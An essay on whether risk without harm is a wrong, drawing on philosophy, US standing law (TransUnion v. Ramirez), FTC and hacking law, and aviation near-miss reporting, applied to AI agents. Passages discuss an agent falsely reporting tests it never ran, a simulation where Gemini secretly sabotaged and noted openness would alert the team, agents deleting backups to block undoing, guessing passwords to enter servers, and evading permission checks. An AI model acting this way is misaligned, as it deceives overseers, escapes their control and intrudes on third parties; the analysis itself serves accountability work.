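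A clean record is some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an engineer thinks the risk of harm per run is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A thousand runs would all be harmless 37% of the time at the higher risk and 90% of the time at the lower one, so seeing a thousand harmless runs should raise her confidence in the lower risk only from 50% to about 71%.

The problem is worse if the risks are linked, as they may be when every copy of a model has the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 commands destroy something or none do. The company then has a 99.9% chance of losing nothing and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected cost is still $1 million, but the record will almost always be clean.

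Expected-harm reasoning has an advantage over theories of rights when conduct is useful as well as risky. Sober drivers also endanger people, so a right never to be put in danger would rule out driving altogether. A rights theorist therefore has to say which risks are acceptable. Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that legal theorists who reject cost-benefit analysis have mostly discussed who should pay after an accident. She says they have either not explained what made the conduct wrong or used tests that look like cost-benefit analysis. In her view, imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the event.

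The calculation depends on whose probabilities one uses. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) imagines that Beth aims a revolver at Adam, believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet, when the round is actually a blank. Given what Beth knows, the chance of killing Adam is one in six, but given complete information about the gun, it is zero. The man with the jammed gun may also have had no chance of killing anyone. A harm theorist who used complete information would have to excuse them both, so it makes more sense to use the evidence that the person had or ought to have had.

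The same goes for the agent that reported tests it never ran, even though the code was sound. If one change in fifty contains a fault that the tests would have caught and that costs $5,000 to fix, each false report has an expected cost of $100. That expected cost is reason enough to count the report as a failure, even if we set aside the programmer's rights.

The undetected nap is different, because Ripstein's stranger has removed almost every chance of harm. Suppose there is still a 1-in-10,000 chance that you come home early and get a fright you would have paid $500 to avoid. The expected cost is five cents. The colleague's lie about the door had an even lower expected cost, because he knew the door locked itself. A harm theorist can accept these results and say that both acts were very minor wrongs. But if the objection to the nap were about expected cost, it should weaken with each precaution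 the stranger takes, such as wearing a hairnet, and few people would object less because of that.

### Whether being put at risk is itself a harm

Expected harm explains why the lucky drunk driver acted badly, but it doesn't obviously explain why any particular person would have a complaint against him. Suppose he narrowly missed a pedestrian who had her back to the road and never found out. If being at risk is a harm in itself, he harmed her, and the harm-based view explains her complaint as well.

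In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) defends this idea. As Rowe reports her argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and prefer not to face a chance of harm. Imposing such a risk on them damages that interest and frustrates that preference, so it makes them worse off even if the risk never materialises.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, objects that people generally want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury. A man who wants it to snow so that he can go skiing gets no benefit from the snow if he never goes. Similarly, if the pedestrian isn't injured, she has what she wanted the safety for.

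The legal philosopher John Oberdiek concedes that a risk does no material damage, but he thinks it can set back a person's interest in autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone hides a trap on a path, walking there is no longer an acceptable option for you, even if you never go that way. This loss is closer to Ripstein's idea of having your decisions taken from you than to material damage. Oberdiek has argued for a right against such risks.

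The trap is a good example for him, but many risks are unlike it. Bowen describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, hears a click and never does it again. The housemate wasn't choosing anything at the time, so it is hard to name an option the housemate lost. Playing the same game with a baby would be just as serious, although a baby has no plans to disrupt. The loss of options therefore explains, at best, part of what is wrong with imposing risks.

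A more basic objection is that an unrealised risk makes no difference to the victim's life. Rowe imagines a lottery machine that will fire a gun at Adam if it draws number 13 from twenty balls. Suppose a perfect predictor can tell, as the balls start to tumble, that number 13 won't come up. Someone who knew this and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. If the risk itself harmed Adam, removing it should be worth something.

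Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Adam is at no risk in that story. He takes an objective probability to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much as anyone could. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner is certain that Adam is safe. If it isn't, the risk to Adam is a fact about the world, much as the temperature is, and it can set back his interest in safety without his noticing. This answers Rowe, but it makes whether the driver harmed the pedestrian depend on how predictable the world is in principle, which no accident investigator could establish.

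Bowen also gives a numerical argument. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance, and the shock does 100 units of harm. If the risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, it harms the first person by 50 units and the second by 25. If both then get the shock, the totals are 150 and 125, though intuitively the two have suffered equally. Finkelstein suggests that once the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the same shock left the first person 50 units worse off than escaping it would have, and the second 75. Bowen sees no good explanation for this difference, and it is hard to think of one.

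Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of the desire-based account but agrees that the dominant view is against it. Courts have mostly taken the same side, since a claim for negligence normally requires actual harm, a rule that Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge. (Whether a risk of future harm is enough to bring a lawsuit in the US federal courts was at issue in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*.)

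If an unrealised risk isn't a harm, the pedestrian can still have a different complaint. Rowe's opening example is a drunk woman who narrowly misses a man on the pavement, and he thinks she plausibly wrongs him. Lewis notes that Dee breaches his victim's rights not to be harmed and not to be endangered, while Dum breaches only the second. It seems most natural to say that the driver also breached the pedestrian's right not to be endangered. But as Bowen observes, many theorists measure a right's importance by how much harm its breach would do, and a right against being endangered has to be stronger when the danger is greater. So even someone who thinks the driver wronged her will probably need to know how likely and how large the threatened harm was to say how serious the wrong was.

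### What an attempt requires

The drunk driver was reckless, but he was trying to get home, not to hurt anyone. The man with the jammed gun attempted murder because he wanted someone dead. To prove an attempt in English law, a prosecutor has to show that the accused intended to commit the crime and did more than merely prepare for it. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, although an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder itself. A bullet in a wall could come from an attempted murder, a warning shot or careless handling, depending on what the person holding the gun was trying to do.

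So saying that an AI agent attempted sabotage is a stronger claim than saying it did something dangerous. An agent that deletes a backup because it mistakes it for a temporary file has endangered the project. If it deletes the same backup so that nobody can undo its changes, it has attempted sabotage, even if a second backup exists.

Courts can't observe intentions either, so they infer them from what people do. Lewis's signs of a wholehearted attempt are useful for models too: careful planning, precautions against failure, effort, persistence and repeated tries. Testers can also check whether an agent reports a refused command or looks for a way around the permission check, and whether it stops once it has got the result by other means. They can run the same situation again with one detail changed, which no court can do with Dum. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini committed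 secret sabotage in many runs, and at least once it first wrote that a more open method would alert the team. That is strong behavioural evidence of a purpose, at least within that scenario.

It supports the claim that the model selects actions because they lead to a particular result. The written reasoning is too unreliable to settle whether the model wants that result in the sense that makes Dum wicked. The model might instead be continuing a familiar kind of story about sabotage, with no aim that would persist in a different setting. Running many different scenarios with the same opportunity for sabotage would help to distinguish these possibilities.

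The weaker claim may be enough to predict harm. An agent that selects its actions to produce a harmful result is more dangerous than one that causes harm by mistake, because it will tend to find the gaps in whatever safeguards it meets. Blaming the model as one would blame Dum requires the stronger claim, which no behavioural test yet establishes.

Often an investigator has only one transcript of a deletion and can't rerun the episode. Calling the agent reckless instead of malicious doesn't avoid the difficulty, because recklessness means knowing about the danger and carrying on. Negligence is easier to establish because it requires only that the conduct fell below what a careful operator would have done, which an investigator can check without knowing what the model was trying to do.

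## TransUnion v. Ramirez: suing when nothing has been lost

The pedestrian whom the drunk driver narrowly missed may have a moral complaint against him, but she would probably fail if she sued him for damages in a US federal court. To have standing to sue there, she must have suffered a sufficient injury herself. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a company's breach of a person's statutory right is not a sufficient injury unless it also causes her concrete harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that it would ordinarily be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit" if a woman got home safely after driving a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who was swerving across lanes.

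### The false alerts

TransUnion is one of the three big US credit bureaus, which collect financial information about people and sell reports on them to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began to sell an extra service that checked a person's name against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans generally may not do business with. The software compared only first and last names. If both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the person's credit report. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list.

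Sergio Ramirez found out that he was one of them in February 2011, when he tried to buy a car and the salesman refused because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file, the company sent it without the alert, followed by a separate letter that mentioned the possible match but left out the required summary of his rights. He then cancelled a trip to Mexico.

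TransUnion already knew about the problem. Sandra Cortez had sued it in 2005 because it matched her with a woman on the list who had a similar name and was 27 years younger. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began to require names to match exactly and to call the result a "potential match", but it still didn't compare dates of birth.

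Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself, who received similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, to show people their whole file on request and to enclose a summary of their rights. If a bureau wilfully violates someone's rights, that person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. The jury found that TransUnion had broken all three rules and awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

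Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven months. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditors in that time. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 could sue over the alerts. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them.

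### The majority's test

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, specific to him and either actual or imminent. He must also show that the defendant probably caused the injury and that a court could probably remedy it.

*Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) had left the word "concrete" unclear. Thomas Robins complained that his profile on Spokeo, a people-search website, wrongly said he was married with children and had a graduate degree. The Court said that a bare breach of procedure was not a concrete injury but that a risk of real harm sometimes could be, and it sent the case back to the lower court. Other courts then had trouble applying this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) gives the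 example of shops that printed too many digits of a customer's card number on a receipt. One appeals court held that printing ten digits did no concrete harm, and another held that printing sixteen did.

The majority's test in *TransUnion*, built on a phrase from *Spokeo*, is whether the plaintiff's harm has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally let people sue over. Physical injury and loss of money easily qualify. So do some intangible harms, such as damage to reputation, the disclosure of private information and intrusion on someone's seclusion. Congress can let people sue over real harms that the law had previously ignored, but it can't turn something harmless into an injury by passing a statute.

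The traditional harm closest to a false alert was defamation. Calling someone a potential terrorist is close enough to calling him a terrorist, so the 1,853 people whose alerts had been sent to third parties had standing. The other 6,332 did not, because a defamatory statement has to reach a third party. Kavanaugh compared their alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

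This notion of harm covers more than leaving someone worse off than he would otherwise have been. Someone who spies on a neighbour unnoticed may leave him no worse off, yet the majority lists intrusion on seclusion among its examples. Trespass to land would presumably qualify too, because landowners have been able to sue over it for centuries. The majority's "concrete harm" therefore includes some breaches of rights that are harmless on the harm-based view, and legal history determines which ones.

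One of the majority's reasons for requiring harm concerns who enforces the law, and has little to do with ethics. If a factory in Maine pollutes a woman's land, she can sue, but a man in Hawaii can't, even if Congress passes a law allowing it, because the pollution did nothing to him. If he could sue, Congress could let any citizen collect money from any business that broke any federal law. Private plaintiffs and their lawyers would then decide which offenders to pursue, instead of the executive branch, which answers to voters.

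### Why risk can support an injunction but not damages

The 6,332 also argued that the alerts had put them at risk, since TransUnion might have sold their reports at any moment. The majority replied that someone exposed to a risk can seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) to prevent the harm, provided the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Damages, it reasoned, compensate for something that has already happened, so a plaintiff can seek them over harm that has occurred, but not over a risk that hasn't led to harm by the time a court considers the claim.

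The Court's position is close to that of philosophers who deny that being at risk is itself a harm. The Court left open whether people could sue if they knew about a danger and suffered distress because of it. That didn't help the 6,332 class members, because there was no evidence that they knew about the alerts. Kavanaugh observed that if they won, many of them would first learn of their "injury" when a cheque arrived.

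He also said the risk was too speculative, which is less convincing. TransUnion's business was selling credit reports, and in seven months it sent out reports on 22.6% of the group. The claim covered 46 months. If reports had gone out at the same rate throughout, and everyone had been equally likely to have theirs sent in each seven-month period, about 81% of the group would have had a false alert sent to a creditor. That figure is probably too high, since some people rarely apply for credit, but the true one was surely well above 22.6%.

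Kavanaugh called a version of this argument serious but rejected it, because the plaintiffs had to prove that TransUnion had sent their reports out, and their lawyers could have contacted the people concerned to find out. This is a reasonable rule of evidence, but it means the 6,332 probably included many people who had suffered the same harm as the 1,853 and couldn't show it.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, argued that a person can sue over the breach of a private right alone. He relied on an old distinction between duties owed to a particular person and duties owed to the whole community. A landowner could sue a trespasser without showing any damage, but someone who complained that a neighbour was overgrazing public land had to show that he had lost something. In 1790, the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed sums from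 infringers without proof of financial loss. In 1813, Justice Joseph Story held that a patent holder could sue a man merely for building a copy of his machine. TransUnion owed its duties to each consumer individually, so in Thomas's view all 8,185 could sue.

This is the rights-based view applied to who may go to court. The majority objected that Congress could then turn any public duty into a private right by rewording it. Congress could, for example, give every American a personal right to clean air and $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country. The objection is fair, because Thomas's test depends heavily on how Congress words a duty. It has less force in this case, because a credit file is about one identifiable person, whereas everyone breathes the same air.

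Thomas also argued that the 6,332 would have standing even if harm were necessary. He asked what percentage would be enough if a chance of nearly 25% in seven months was too small a risk, and the majority didn't give one.

Justice Elena Kagan agreed with nearly all of this but wrote separately because she accepted, following *Spokeo*, that a plaintiff needs a real harm or a risk of one. She thought Congress was better than judges at deciding what counts as one. Judges, in her view, should overrule Congress only when it could not reasonably have thought that a lawsuit would help compensate for a harm or prevent one. She also asked why it was so speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

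### An agent that copies nothing

Standing lets a plaintiff sue in federal court, but to win she must also prove the elements of her claim, the facts the law requires for that kind of wrong. Only some torts (civil wrongs for which a court can order a remedy) require damage.

Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent guesses a password, logs in to one supplier's server, reads a list of file names, copies nothing and leaves. The server works as well as before. A week later, an engineer at the supplier notices the intrusion in a log.

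The supplier would have a better claim if the retailer had sent a delivery van across the supplier's car park after being told not to. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company wanted to deliver a mobile home across a field owned by Harvey and Lois Jacque. The Jacques repeatedly refused, but the company's workers cleared a path through the snow and hauled the home across anyway, without damaging the field. The jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld both. It reasoned that a right to keep people off one's land means little if the state won't enforce it, and that the company's $30 fine would deter nobody.

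But a server is movable property, and the law treats interference with movable property differently. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over almost two years. Intel asked him to stop and tried to block the messages. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that he had not committed a trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time employees spent reading them did not count as an injury to the computers. The supplier would probably lose under this standard.

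One practical reason for treating land differently from servers is that people can acquire a legal right to cross someone's land, but not to use someone's server, by doing so openly for years. A landowner therefore needs a way to object before any damage occurs.

The supplier would do no better by suing for negligence, which requires actual damage. The engineer's time cost money, but courts rarely award damages for negligence where the only loss is financial.

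The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards this. If the engineer spends 20 hours checking the server herself, at $150 an hour, the supplier has lost $3,000 and has no claim under the Act. If the supplier reasonably hires an outside firm for $12,000, it may have a claim, even though the agent did the same thing. The $3,000 loss would probably be enough for standing, since even a small loss of money is a concrete harm, but it falls short of the Act's threshold.

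Asking for nominal damages, a token sum, wouldn't help either. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), campus police had stopped a student from talking about his faith at a public college in Georgia. After he sued, the college dropped the policy and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Eight of the nine justices let the case continue because nominal damages can redress a completed violation of a right. But a plaintiff still needs a concrete injury, and the *TransUnion* majority accepts interference with free speech as one. A claim that requires damage to a computer would still fail without that damage, even if the plaintiff asked for only one dollar.

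The supplier would also have trouble finding someone to blame. It can't sue the agent, so it would have to sue the retailer or the developer. In the Jacques' case, a manager had told the workers to get the home across, whereas the retailer only asked for a comparison of prices. The hacking law and the rule about harmless trespass to land both require an intentional entry. Under the usual American rule, someone who carelessly causes an entry onto land is liable only if it does harm. So if nobody at either company intended the agent to break in, the supplier will probably have to sue for carelessness, which requires damage. A harmless intrusion may therefore be hardest to sue over when the agent acts most independently of its user.

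### Who can act without a harmed plaintiff

Prosecutors can bring charges even when nobody has lost anything. Under the federal hacking law, it is a crime to break into a computer intentionally and obtain information from it, and reading the information counts as obtaining it. But a prosecutor would still need to show that a person intended the break-in.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a consumer to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. This is close to a test of expected harm, since the loss need not have happened yet. Small losses to many people can also add up to a substantial injury.

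The Federal Trade Commission has interpreted "injury" broadly. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software, but there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the agency hadn't shown that harm was likely. The commissioners overruled him the next year, partly because they considered the disclosure of sensitive medical information an injury in itself. An appeals court struck down their order in 2018 for being too vague, without deciding whether they were right about the injury.

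A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. If a developer advertises that its agent never goes beyond the permissions a user sets, and the agent often does, the advertisement may be deceptive even if no customer has suffered a loss. The agency's 1983 policy statement explains the rule in terms of harm, though it looks like a rule about rights. The statement treats a material falsehood as likely to injure consumers, because they might have chosen differently if they had known the truth.

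In 2026 the agency began to look at AI companies in this way. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later the FTC demanded documents from both companies, as *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Curi's account. The marketing materials would matter most to a case about deception, and the incidents and safeguards to one about unfairness. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony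 from Anthropic's executives, though none of these demands is a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

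Several of the events in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) did little obvious damage. The complaint alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It also cites more serious incidents, and warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could cause a catastrophe.

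California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The day after the filing, none of the companies had filed a response and no court had ruled.

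Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public, even if the practice had not affected them. Some lawyers abused this rule by demanding settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and California's voters changed it. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and have "lost money or property" because of the practice. The state's attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without that loss.

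So the groups still have to show a loss, although state courts aren't bound by Article III. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), they allege that they suffered one because advances in AI forced them to redirect resources from planned activities to the threats these systems pose. EconoTimes attributes the claim specifically to Irreplaceable.

This argument has good support in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an association of doctors could sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time helping members deal with one of the insurer's policies. Staff time spent this way counts as lost money or property if the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and wasn't just preparing to sue. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*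 (2024), the US Supreme Court said that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something.

The AI case is harder than the doctors' case. The doctors' staff were responding to one policy of one insurer. The nonprofits object to several practices at five businesses, including work on systems that don't exist yet, and they will have to show that they spent the money because of those practices and not because of AI in general. If they succeed, the loss that lets them sue will be some staff time and a few postponed projects, not the catastrophe they want the court to prevent.

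### What standing leaves undecided

The majority in *TransUnion* held that 6,332 people whose files were never sent out could not collect damages in federal court for the false alerts in them. It did not say that those alerts wronged nobody. For the purposes of the case, it assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in its handling of all 8,185 files. It also accepted that Congress may forbid conduct that harms nobody and that the executive branch may enforce the ban.

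Thomas pointed out in a footnote that class members without standing might still be able to sue in state court, because Article III limits only federal courts. Standing therefore doesn't determine whether TransUnion wronged them. If it did, the same false alert could count as a wrong in state court but not in federal court. Thomas still had reason to object to the result, since a company that keeps the profits from breaking a rule has less incentive to follow it. But that objection concerns how well the law protects a right, and it assumes that TransUnion violated one.

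The rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* doesn't seem to be better evidence that there is nothing wrong with harmless meddling, even though it concerns the tort itself and would apply in any California court. The traditional rule that the court followed also lets owners use reasonable force to stop people from meddling with their goods, even if the meddling does no damage, and it would be strange to allow force against someone who was doing nothing wrong.

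## The near misses before the 2025 Washington airport collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter flew south along the Potomac River in Washington as a PSA Airlines jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport. The air traffic controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could. Seconds later the two aircraft collided about 278 feet above the river, killing all 67 people on board.

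Helicopters and airliners had been passing close to each other near the airport for years. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *TransUnion*, a passenger on one of those earlier flights could not have collected damages just for having been at risk. But dangers in aviation are supposed to be fixed before they cause a loss, and the United States has collected reports of near misses in the air since the 1970s. In this case there was plenty of evidence of the danger, but the people who tried to act on it couldn't get the helicopter route moved.

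### The close encounters

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives counts of close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings.

| Distance between the aircraft | Encounters | Average per month |
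| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |

The first row includes the other two. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near misses. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, and the radar data don't show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it, which the rules allowed. The 85 are more worrying, because an airliner coming in to land covers 1,500 feet in about seven seconds. They occurred about once in every 11,000 take-offs and landings, and in all 85 the airliner was arriving.

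The helicopter route ran along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter over the bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway, and closer if it drifted towards the middle of the river. Of 523 helicopter flights along this stretch in the 13 months before the collision, 260 went above the height limit at some point.

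Pilots and controllers had also reported more than 18 close calls a year. In April 2024, an airline pilot described a collision warning set off by a helicopter about 300 feet below. The controllers had not mentioned the helicopter. The pilot suggested timing landings so that airliners and helicopters didn't cross paths.

### Why the data led to nothing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs most of the country's air traffic control. An FAA computer system that searched radar data for risky encounters flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers were mostly checking whether people had complied with regulations, not how close they had come to an accident. A helicopter could pass very near a jet without breaking a rule if its pilot had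 permission to keep clear by sight. A test based only on rule violations can therefore miss serious danger.

Other organisations had incomplete information. PSA Airlines didn't have access to the FAA's radar-based counts. The Army didn't ask the FAA for data or collect flight data from its own helicopters for safety purposes, and its near-miss system contained no reports from the area. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off a collision warning in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

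There was also no agreed definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or follow trends. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt one and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group. The group proposed moving or removing that section of the helicopter route, and later asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused to add the markings because it used them only for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting little explanation of why the route wasn't moved. The FAA removed it after the collision. More reports alone might not have helped, since the controllers already knew the route was dangerous but lacked the authority to change it.

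### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, also near Washington, descended too early because of a misunderstood instruction and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

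The FAA responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. NASA doesn't regulate airlines or discipline pilots, so people have less reason to fear telling it about their mistakes. Anyone can report a hazard or an unsafe event, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. NASA removes details that could identify people. It also stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.

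The receipt is valuable because the FAA may hear about the same event from someone else. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- They broke the rule by accident, not deliberately.
- The event didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unfit for the job.
- The FAA hasn't found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
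- They sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a violation but waives the penalty, so a harmless mistake can count as a failure without anyone being punished. Reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Those figures are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true, and under 20% of them enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The NTSB searched that database for close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National and found 33 reports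 from 1988 to 2024, far fewer than the 85 serious encounters that radar picked up in 39 months. The reports are more useful for explaining why an encounter happened, for instance because one controller was doing two jobs or a radio message was garbled.

### Rating a safeguard that failed

The nuclear industry scores events even when nobody was hurt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. It has seven levels, each intended to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated level 7, Three Mile Island level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation level 4.

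The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells raters to assess an event's effects on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident or limit its effects. The event gets the highest of the three ratings. The rating for defence in depth depends on how bad the consequences could have been and how much protection was left. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radioactive material escaped, but the event is rated level 3.

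Level 3 is the highest rating an event can get for weakened safeguards alone. This limit is strange in terms of expected harm. If each level is ten times as severe as the last, a 10% chance of a level 7 disaster is as bad, on average, as a certain level 6. A near miss at level 3 is therefore rated as if it carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of another Chernobyl, even if the real chance was much higher. The limit makes more sense for communicating with the public, who would probably be confused to hear that a fire with no radioactive release was worse than Three Mile Island.

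### Whether small accidents predict large ones

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom will reduce the deaths at the top.

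Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because the records behind them are not available, as the safety specialist Fred Manuele, one of his main critics, pointed out. The ratio also varies between activities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and 18% did minor or temporary harm. Heinrich's ratio would give 91% and 9%.

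The more important criticism is that minor accidents may have different causes from disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Getting workers to hold the handrail prevents falls, but it doesn't stop anyone from overfilling a tower.

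This criticism is much weaker when applied to the 85 encounters over the Potomac. They involved the same kinds of aircraft in the same airspace as the collision, and the difference between an encounter and a collision was often timing. A near miss is strong evidence of a coming disaster when both would have the same cause, and the ratio of near misses to disasters matters much less.

### Reading a near miss as a success

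Even when a near miss is good evidence of danger, people tend to draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students tended to rate such decisions more highly when they turned out well, even though they knew everything the physician had known. Those who were asked generally agreed that the outcome shouldn't affect their judgement.

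Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley extended this to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students and people in the space industry to assess a fictional manager who had made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project, such as skipping a review to save time. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another it failed, and in a third the spacecraft developed a fault and survived only because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and more highly than after the failure.

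Another of their experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through a storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had got through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on than those who knew nothing about its past. Both groups had the same information about the odds of failure, so the earlier luck should have made no difference.

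The way a near miss is described can change whether it makes people complacent or cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people who heard about a hurricane that did no damage became less inclined to protect themselves, while people who heard that it had almost caused a disaster became more cautious. "The permission check worked" and "the agent tried to delete the customer database" could describe the same event, but the first description is more likely to make a developer complacent.

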